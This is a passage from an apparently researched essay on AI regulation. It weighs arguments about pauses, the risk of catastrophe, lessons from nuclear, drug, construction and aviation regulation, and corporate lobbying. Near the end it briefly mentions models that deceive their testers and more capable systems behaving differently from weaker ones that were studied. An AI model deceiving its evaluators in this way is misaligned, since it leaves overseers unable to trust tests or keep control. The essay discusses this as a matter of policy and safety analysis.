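Cowen said the United States regulated AI "off the books" instead of by law. The AI companies keep national security officials informed about their progress. If the officials saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, and stricter rules would probably follow. This gives the companies a reason to show officials reasonably safe products. Cowen thought the arrangement had worked fairly well but could not last forever. He trusts the companies more than any administration, but he expects a government with no control to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants continual interference that gives officials some control, but not too much.

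Cowen's position differs greatly from the claim that regulators cannot know enough. His arrangement works only if the security officials can recognise a dangerous model and the companies believe that Congress might act. If sceptics persuaded everyone that formal rules were always a mistake, the threat of legislation would disappear. His evidence that the system works is that no major catastrophe has happened, but that would also be true if the danger came from models nobody had built yet.

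Cowen also signed a 2026 statement on the economics of AI, along with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and people from the technology industry. According to the Cato Institute, it urged economists and policymakers to "act now" to understand the economic effects, and to build institutions that would "steer the technology to complement humans and benefit society". Cochrane objected that economists were already studying little else, and that the signatories proposed to steer AI while admitting they did not know what it would do. He wanted them to identify a market failure first, then show how a rule would fix it. His host, Ryan Bourne, worried that "complement humans" meant preventing automation, the source of much of the economic gain.

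The statement is vague enough that Cowen could sign it and still oppose licences for AI models, though the word "steer" fits awkwardly with his opinion of Congress. Cato's criticism is about jobs, where waiting is fairly safe because governments can help displaced workers after the losses appear. Cochrane went further and grouped fears about AI with fears about the population bomb and the exhaustion of natural resources. He was doubting the danger itself, so someone who accepts a real chance of catastrophe needs a different premise to reach his conclusion.

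### Hanson and the record of blocked changes

In *This Time Is Always Different* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), Robin Hanson argues that the last few centuries have brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented by some measure. Frightened people have often managed to block a change in one region for a time, and on average those regions did badly. He grants that each change probably carried some risk of enormous losses. He concludes that anyone who wants to block AI should give concrete reasons to expect it to be worse than the earlier changes. Saying that AI is different is not enough, because the earlier changes were different too.

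The historical record cannot include the catastrophe that safety advocates fear, because even if one big technology in a hundred destroyed civilisation, historians would find only technologies that people had survived. A reader of Overcoming Bias also objected that Hanson's evidence comes from regions that blocked something while their neighbours went ahead, whereas a worldwide pause would leave no neighbours to compare with. Nobody would fall behind, so the world would avoid part of the harm those regions suffered, but it would still lose whatever benefits AI would have brought during the pause.

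Hanson adds that nobody has seen a committee hold back a big change until it looked good and then allow it. He says such bodies have typically blocked change indefinitely. When a reader asked for an example, he gave nuclear energy. The reader replied that the United States alone has more than 90 working reactors. Hanson answered that the potential was far larger, which may be true but is a weaker claim than that nuclear energy was blocked indefinitely. On a much smaller scale, the FDA holds back new medicines and then approves some of them.

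His last argument against a pause is that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so a pause would teach them little. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to work out how much that matters. A pause removes the danger that comes with each new step in capability. The systems that already exist remain dangerous, so every month of waiting adds some exposure. If that exposure is w a month and the pause lasts δ months, a pause in which researchers learn nothing simply adds w × δ to the danger. If research reduces the danger at a rate m each month, the added exposure is

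w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m,

and the systems that come afterwards are safer as well.

Suppose, with invented figures, that existing systems add 0.2 percentage points of risk a month and that the systems built after a pause would add 10 points. If researchers learn nothing during a twelve-month pause, the total rises from 10 points to 12.4. If they cut the risk by about 5 per cent a month, and what they learn also applies to the later systems, the total falls to roughly 7.3. If they cut it by 2 per cent a month, the total stays at 10. In this example, Hanson's argument holds only if research during a pause is nearly useless or existing systems are quite dangerous.

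Whether it would be useless depends on which work stops. A ban on all AI research would fit his description, but if companies could keep studying a powerful model they had finished but not released, they would still learn from experience with it.

Hanson is also confident for reasons that have little to do with pauses: he thinks the danger is small and warning signs will appear in time. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson put the chance that a sudden leap in AI ends the world below 1 per cent. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. If he is right on both points, there is little need to argue about what regulators know.

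### The race with other countries

Cowen also argues, in his March column in The Free Press, that America's rivals would not slow down if America did. On this view, even perfect knowledge of how to make AI safe would not help much if the country that applied it lost the lead to one that didn't.

He doesn't want Washington to act unchecked either. In the column's closing passage, which he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he cites the Vietnam War as a precedent. So he wants the United States to lead while its citizens remain suspicious of how it uses that lead. He admits that the mix of ideologies this requires is "not entirely consistent".

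The race argument assumes that safety rules would meaningfully shrink America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that it matters a great deal who gets to powerful AI first, but finds the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". The effect depends on the rule, since publishing a safety plan would barely burden a large company, while a two-year ban would delay it by two years.

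Gilad Abiri, a law professor, disputed the other half of the argument in his 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argued that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any lead to last, and that countries which remove safeguards to get ahead make everyone less safe, including themselves. In a hypothetical race between two countries, dropping safety rules might put either one three months further ahead but raise the risk to the whole world by two percentage points. If both drop their rules, neither gains on the other and the risk is four points higher. Each may still be tempted to drop them, because it gets all of the lead and bears only part of the risk.

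Abiri's reasoning is a strong case for an agreement between the rivals, but it is less useful to a country deciding alone. If the United States kept its rules and China did not, the danger would rise by two points instead of four. However, the United States would also be three months behind, and Cowen could reasonably ask what China would do with the lead.

An agreement might not last long enough either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals who could race or pause together. In the main version, racing ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a two-year pause that both sides obey reduces this to 6.7 per cent. The size of that drop depends largely on the levels of danger the model assumes. If AI's most rapid growth takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the same pause leaves a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cheating also becomes more attractive as the pause goes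 on, because the trailing side would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. The latest review date the agreement can support is about month 19. Cowen may therefore be right to distrust open-ended restraint, but a short pause with a fixed review remains possible.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

The economist James Broughel has warned against basing policy on tiny chances of vast harm. If extinction would mean the loss of a quadrillion lives, counting everyone who might otherwise be born later, then a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it is worth as much as saving a million lives, and almost any measure looks worthwhile. The opposite measure looks just as worthwhile if someone suggests a one-in-a-billion chance that the first would cause extinction.

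Some scholars argue for precaution on the grounds that even a very low chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock respond that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Both developing it and forgoing it may therefore risk a nearly infinite loss, and the calculation no longer shows which to choose.

This is a good objection to anyone who relies on a one-in-a-billion chance. But Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, puts the risk at a little over 10 per cent and is wary of strong controls. People routinely insure against comparable risks. A sceptic who uses Broughel's warning against such an estimate has to argue that the true figure is tiny, and so no longer accepts the risk.

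### Building capacity without imposing rules

Winter and Bullock think governments can respect the argument from ignorance without simply waiting. Their "radical optionality" means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. They assume that AI has a real chance of becoming as significant as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that its dangers are deeply uncertain. They also assume that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such military importance, and that the institutions to do it well take years to build.

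If those assumptions hold, waiting for proof of danger only delays regulation, and frightened officials with few experts will then write the rules in a hurry. Sceptics who dislike clumsy regulation therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator in place beforehand.

They mostly propose measures that would help governments learn, such as hiring technical staff, testing frontier models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring reports from developers. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A weak rule like this might not prevent any disaster by itself, but it would give officials practice in handling sensitive information and help them learn what a stronger rule should cover.

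They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A legislature might decide today that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must meet stricter security standards. Government would still be reactive, as Ball wants, but it would have its response prepared in advance. Somebody still has to choose the trigger and a reliable test for it, but that takes less foresight than writing a full set of standards.

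Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on all this. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the spending many times over. This resembles the reasoning Broughel warns about, although 5 per cent is not a tiny probability and wasted money does less lasting damage than a wrong rule. Their stronger evidence is that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

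Sceptics worry that an agency able to act will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agency. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, partly because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Ball's complaint that the June 2026 order on AI testing amounts to licensing is the kind these sceptics would expect. But the private oversight he prefers would also need competent officials, because his proposal includes a government office to license the private overseers and remove the bad ones.

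### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

Delay also means more deaths if AI would have prevented them. In April 2024, Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo made a rough estimate of this tradeoff in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. About 0.7 per cent of the world's people die each year. If successful AI would have saved them, a one-year pause must reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

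A slightly fuller version starts with the chance r that AI kills everyone if there is no pause. The share of people now alive who survive is then 1 − r. With a pause, a share d die while waiting, and the chance of catastrophe falls by x, so (1 − d)(1 − r + x) survive. The pause saves lives if

x > d(1 − r) / (1 − d).

AI would have saved the people who die during the pause only if it had gone well, so the pause needs to achieve less to be worthwhile when r is high.

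| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Cut needed from a one-year pause | Cut needed from a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 points | 7.2 points, which is impossible |
| 10% | 0.63 points | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 0.35 points | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 0.14 points | 1.5 points |

Someone who shares Hanson's optimism would need a one-year pause to remove 70 per cent of the danger. At Barnett's estimate of the danger, a little over 10 per cent, the pause would have to remove about 6 per cent of it. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could do this, but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard for how it would. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points.

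Kokotajlo also guessed that a one-year pause would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year one. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, and a ten-year pause would cut it to 2 per cent and a one-year pause to 6 per cent. Then 90 per cent of people now alive survive with no pause, about 91 per cent with a ten-year pause and about 93 per cent with a one-year pause. So the calculation can favour a short pause and still be a strong argument against a long one.

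The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The calculation assumes that AI would otherwise save everyone who dies in the year of delay. If AI would cure only half of them, the threshold halves. The calculation also counts each death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would give them ten more years each, while a catastrophe would take forty from the average person, the threshold falls to about a quarter of its original value. Future generations are left out too, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept a long delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. Counting any harm from enforcing the pause, such as the tyranny that Ngo feared, would instead raise the threshold.

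In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) took the same approach much further. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch at once or never, and r is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average whenever (1 − r) × 1,400 is more than 40. That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption, and it would fall to 33 per cent if AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

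When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he finds that for many of the parameter values he tries, it is best to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can first experiment on it. He thinks even a 50-year wait might make sense if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent without advanced AI.

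Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). A commenter on LessWrong objected that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration, although it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the paper isolates one part of a larger moral question. Bostrom says it does not support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, an exemption for national security might move the work into the military, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards.

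His preferred pause must also be timed well. If it comes too early, researchers will not have the system they most need to study, and the public may be less willing to pause again. A company could choose the moment itself if its competitors would wait. Otherwise a government would have to recognise when a model had become capable enough, and Winter and Bullock want governments to start learning now how to test for that.

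## What the regulation of nuclear power, medicines, construction and aviation shows

Both sides also argue from history. Tabarrok and Hanson cite nuclear power as a warning, Tabarrok also cites American environmental law, and many sceptics cite the FDA. Safety advocates usually cite aviation in reply. Decades of research by economists and engineers in these fields support parts of each side's argument.

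### Nuclear power

Sceptics often say that regulators made reactors too expensive to compete and that people burned coal instead. American reactors did become expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compared the construction costs of 107 US plants, excluding interest. Costs more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled, whereas in most industries costs fall with experience. A switch to more elaborate reactors does not explain this, because costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

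One study of why nuclear plants became more expensive divided the cost of a standard plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and administration, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, says these costs include the reviews and equipment checks needed to meet changing requirements. A government cost database of the period also attributed rising costs to new rules, constant redesign and managers' preoccupation with inspectors. But indirect costs also include payroll taxes and temporary buildings, so the 72 per cent is not an estimate of what regulation added.

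Eash-Gates and colleagues made a closer estimate for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site. Another 30 per cent came from research and development, chiefly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. That leaves about 40 per cent for declining performance on site. Surveys suggest workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management and missing materials or tools.

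Regulation's full share could be well above 30 per cent, because the new design was partly meant to improve safety and constant rule changes may have hurt morale. But the containment building is the plant's largest safety structure, so inspectors may have interfered less with the rest of the plant. The building's direct costs were also only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total, so it is a small sample.

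Comparisons between countries also suggest mixed causes. Heikkilä's Finnish thesis, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin*, found that features added to satisfy European rules explained a significant part of one cost gap between reactor designs. But the same French-designed reactor cost far more at Hinkley Point in Britain than at Taishan in China, largely because of labour and commodity prices. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* attributes recent overruns to a mixture of regulation, design choices and mismanagement. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* cautions that older studies dealt almost entirely with the United States and France.

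The cost of nuclear power matters because the alternatives can be deadly. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if coal replaces it, about 200 more people die each year. If gas replaces it, at about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, about 20 more die.

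A safety rule can therefore cause deaths by making the safer product more expensive. However, nuclear power's low death rate comes from reactors that regulators inspected, and nobody knows how many people would have died without inspections. Some of the regulation may have saved many lives while the last rules added caused more deaths than they prevented.

Tabarrok also claims that governments restricted civilian reactors while they built weapons. The American dates fit this claim poorly. The stockpile peaked in the mid-1960s at more than 31,000 warheads, when the Atomic Energy Commission was promoting civilian reactors as well as regulating them. Congress had also limited reactor owners' liability for accidents. Much of the tightening of reactor rules came in the 1970s, after the stockpile had begun to shrink. Tabarrok is right that rules for power stations did nothing to stop the arms race,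 but the arms race did not depend on them either. The Commission's double role is a better example for public-choice economists. Congress eventually split the agency because it was promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate.

### Medicines

A 1938 law required American companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which Congress passed in 1962, also required companies to prove that a drug worked, submit their plans before testing it on people, and wait for the FDA's approval however long that took. The number of drugs based on new chemical compounds that reached the market fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71.

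The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the change in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the supply of new drugs responded to demand, then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 without the new law. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that he estimated patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs, but lost $300–400 million because of fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all prescriptions.

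The weak point is the shortfall, which might have had other causes. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate these causes from the effect of regulation by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science and faced the same scandal, but until 1971 they did not have to prove that their drugs worked.

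Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would also have fallen threefold without the law, then the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Statistical models estimated that the law raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. This suggests that the law had a large effect but that Peltzman was wrong to blame it for the entire decline.

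Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963, and its companies also developed drugs for American patients, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation. But the result also depends on the end date. By 1970–74 productivity had fallen by similar amounts in the two countries, eightfold in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues thought Britain's stricter 1971 law was a plausible reason for the narrower gap. Someone who blames the decline on a shortage of new scientific opportunities could answer that the shortage reached Britain a few years later.

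Fewer new drugs need not mean worse health. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the FDA's caution. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two British heart drugs. Practolol later proved highly toxic, and doctors no longer use it. One bad example does not overturn Wardell's comparison, but it shows that a drug's benefits are hard to judge before people know its harms.

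Thalidomide is the clearest case of an approval requirement preventing harm. Thousands of children were born with deformities in countries that allowed its sale. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because the company had not tested it adequately. Critics point out that she did this under the 1938 law. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has since caused more deaths by discouraging useful drugs.

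They are right about the requirement to prove that drugs work, but the law also dealt with a gap that thalidomide had exposed. Companies had been able to give unapproved drugs to doctors as "experiments" with almost no supervision. By Seidman's account, about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and ten deformed babies were born to women who took it early in pregnancy. Kelsey's refusal also took unusual courage, because under the old system the drug would have gone on sale automatically if she had let the deadline pass.

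The FDA's incentives do favour delay. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the 1970s, said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals and none that he could find about a failure to approve. People harmed by a bad drug can testify, but patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved usually never know it. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new heart drugs, apparently because one official distrusted the companies. Its managers then recognised the problem and removed some bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell himself told the Senate that the FDA had improved markedly.

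In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for meeting deadlines. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) found that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. A companion study, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), estimated that quicker access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000. The first figure is less certain than it looks because the study converted economic gains into years of life instead of counting lives saved directly. Still, even its most pessimistic comparison puts the gain from faster reviews at about three times the loss.

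However, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems afterwards. An earlier study by Daniel Carpenter, described by the Harvard News Office (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons as drugs approved in the months after one. FDA officials disputed that study. If Carpenter is right, the FDA rushed some approvals to meet deadlines even though it was too slow in general.

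Most of this evidence suggests that an FDA for AI would be too cautious, which is a serious drawback for people who expect AI to cure diseases. Evidence of excessive caution does not support Tabarrok's prediction that regulators would ignore the danger, and someone who fears extinction may find an over-cautious agency reassuring.

### Environmental review of construction

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, or NEPA, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before approving or funding it. The largest projects need a full environmental impact statement. Once agencies have done the study, they can still approve a harmful project under NEPA. Tabarrok's complaint about the law rests partly on the claim that it exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms.

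The claim about exemptions is wrong as stated. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* reports that several agencies, including the Department of Energy, have exclusions for some solar and wind projects. A better example for Tabarrok, from the same report, is the Interior Department's 2025 promise to finish reviews of geothermal and various other energy projects within 14 or about 28 days, which left out solar and wind.

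Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, tracked nearly all the large solar, wind and geothermal plants that completed a federal environmental review between 2009 and 2023. These plants made up about 10 per cent of the growth in solar capacity and 3.7 per cent of the growth in wind capacity. According to the amended figures in its paper *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster*, a full environmental impact statement took an average of 26 months for solar projects and 43 for wind, compared with 54 for projects of all kinds.

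So NEPA has directly delayed only a small part of American clean energy. That share could be small because developers avoid federal land to escape the review. Of the 16 solar projects that went through review and have complete records, none was fully operating within five years of its first application, though some of that delay came after the review had finished.

Opponents can also sue, usually by arguing that an agency's study was inadequate. Bennon and Wilson's *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* covers 355 large projects. Nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines and 38 per cent of the wind farms faced lawsuits. Light rail faced them at almost twice the rate of new highways. Resources for the Future, using a longer period and a different sample, found lawsuits against nearly a third of solar projects. It also found that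 agencies won most of the cases it studied, and that projects facing lawsuits took about as long to start operating as those that did not.

The Institute for Progress, a pro-growth think tank, is much more critical. Its *Seven Frequently Asked Questions About NEPA* reports that clean energy accounts for 62 per cent of energy projects undergoing full review and fossil fuels for 16 per cent. These figures show which projects bear the burden now, but they partly reflect what people want to build. The institute makes a stronger point about political interference in *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, which describes how appointees can stall a project for years by asking for more study. For example, the first Trump administration held up New York's congestion charge while supposedly deciding which type of review it needed.

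This case should worry safety advocates who think paperwork is harmless. NEPA is formally a disclosure law, but it can stop a project because the builder has to wait for the study and opponents can challenge the study in court. A law requiring AI developers to publish their test results would carry much less of this risk if they could release a model without waiting for anyone to approve the document.

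### Aviation

Flying has become safer at an astonishing rate. Arnold Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, noted that airlines carried four billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2017 and that accidents killed seven of them. That was an unusually good year, but the long trend is just as impressive. MIT News, in *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer*, gives Arnold Barnett's figures for the whole world:

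| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Governments regulated aviation closely throughout its growth and the fall in its death rate, so strict safety rules are clearly compatible with both. This does not show how much the rules contributed to safety. Arnold Barnett credits better technology, training, and the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents. He does not measure how much each contributed. Airlines would have wanted safer planes even without the rules, because people who are afraid of crashes avoid flying.

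In 2018–22, airline passengers in the countries with the weakest safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the leading group, although airlines everywhere buy most of their large jets from the same few manufacturers. Local conditions must therefore matter a great deal. Regulation may explain the gap, but richer countries also have better airports and more money for training.

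American aviation also shows that a government can stop regulating fares and routes while still regulating safety. Until Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly where and protected established airlines from new competitors, much as public-choice theory predicts. The FAA's safety rules stayed in place, and flying continued to get safer.

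The Boeing 737 MAX is a major failure in the record of aviation regulation. Boeing fitted an old design with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

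The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. In 2020 a US House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the agency, and that some of the employees acting on the FAA's behalf had failed to pass on safety concerns. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

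The FAA depended on Boeing because Boeing had the engineers. Sceptics can fairly call this regulatory capture, and it happened at the agency safety advocates most often praise. But the failure came in work the FAA had handed to the company, so it is a weak argument for trusting companies more. An AI regulator that had to rely on developers' staff could fail in the same way.

### How far the comparisons reach

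Each side has picked cases that suit it, and the conclusions also depend on what people measure. Researchers on nuclear power, drugs and construction mostly measure the burdens of regulation, while the usual aviation statistics describe how safe flying became. Few people cite estimates of how many deaths reactor inspections prevented or how much aviation rules raised fares. Four cases chosen this way can show some of the ways regulation fails, but not how often it does.

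These cases also don't show that regulation usually makes the regulated product more dangerous. Carpenter's work on drug-approval deadlines comes closest, and the problem there was pressure to approve drugs quickly. Reactor rules could cause deaths because coal was available as a substitute, and drug rules could because patients went without treatment. An AI rule would raise the risk of catastrophe in a similar way only if something more dangerous replaced the regulated systems, as in 1a3orn's scenario of research moving abroad. We can't tell from the history of American reactors whether that would happen.

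Particular features of AI resemble particular cases, and none of the four matches it as a whole.

| Feature of AI | Closest case | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know far more than officials | Boeing and the FAA | Engineers largely agree on what makes a plane crash |
| The worst accident could be far worse than any so far | Nuclear power | Even Chernobyl could not have killed everyone |
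| Delay may cost lives | Medicines | A trial tests one drug for one disease, while a general model has countless uses |
| Companies use the product before it is on sale | Experimental use of thalidomide | The tablets harmed the women who took them and their babies, but an AI system could harm people who never used it |
| A product may be out of date within months | Environmental review | A solar farm is still useful after a two-year wait |
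| Anyone with the files can copy the product | None | Reactors and airliners are hard to copy, and drugs need factories |

The most important difference for catastrophic risk is the number of accidents. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so investigators can find a fault, correct it and see whether the death rate falls. Drug regulators can compare thousands of patients. Suppose instead that companies have released 20 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. Even if each model had carried an independent 14 per cent risk of causing one, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none, so the record alone would do little to distinguish a safe technology from a very dangerous one.

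Nuclear engineers partly solve this problem by estimating the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which break often enough to count. AI researchers can also count smaller failures, such as successful cyberattacks or models that deceive their testers, and a regulator could learn from them much as the FAA learns from near misses. That would work well for ordinary misuse. It would be less reliable for a loss of control over AI, because nobody knows how the small failures combine into a large one, and a system capable of causing the disaster might behave differently from the weaker ones researchers had studied.

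## Who has shaped AI rules so far: lobbying, elections and opinion surveys

Public-choice economics predicts that AI companies will usually get their way over the general public when governments write rules for AI. A single law can cost a frontier developer a great deal of money, while most voters would barely notice its effect on their lives. By late 2026, lobbying, elections and surveys had produced enough evidence for a rough test of this prediction.

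### What the companies asked for

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and the researchers did not approach anyone working at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

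| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for research centres and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company built its model |
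| Status | 7 | Suggesting that only engineers who build AI understand it |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

In the best-known theory of capture, which the R Street Institute applies to AI, large companies ask for burdensome rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One, an economist, said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer did think large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to spend money catching up.

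Whether a company favors regulation depends partly on who its rivals are. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $100 million might have to close, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could gain by supporting the rule. But if its serious rivals are also very large, they can all afford the tests. The rule then adds to their costs without removing a competitor, so they all have a reason to lobby against it. Capture in that case produces too little regulation. Frontier AI looks more like a market of large rivals, which may be why most interviewees worried about weak rules.

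Some interviewees gave examples from the European Union's AI Act. Companies tried to widen its exemption for open-source models and raise its compute thresholds so that it would cover fewer models. Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. One interviewee worried that companies would get lawmakers to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use those models. In the mathematical model by Laufer and colleagues, that arrangement can leave a product less safe than it would be with no rule at all.

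These are the impressions of a small group, whom the researchers found partly through referrals, at a time when few AI laws were in force. Most of the group did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but described heavy influence that might lead to capture later.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025 (the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits) and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate influence. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. This agrees with the interviews about which way most companies push. But the count depends on what was published around those events, when lobbying was probably at its most intense, and it doesn't measure how often the lobbying worked.

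Warnings about capture can themselves be a form of lobbying. The LessWrong page *Reverse Regulatory Capture* defines its title as the tactic of crying "regulatory capture" to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls to wait for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' practice of denying a risk and delaying action on it. The comparison is a reason to check who is paying for an argument, but it does not refute Ball's doubts about what regulators can know.

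### Lobbyists, comments and state laws

Companies lobby on AI more than any other group. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In 2023, 77 per cent of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry.

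One interviewee predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because those officials would have the best connections. Ball's move from the White House to OpenAI roughly fits the prediction, although the AI Action Plan he drafted was a policy document with few binding rules.

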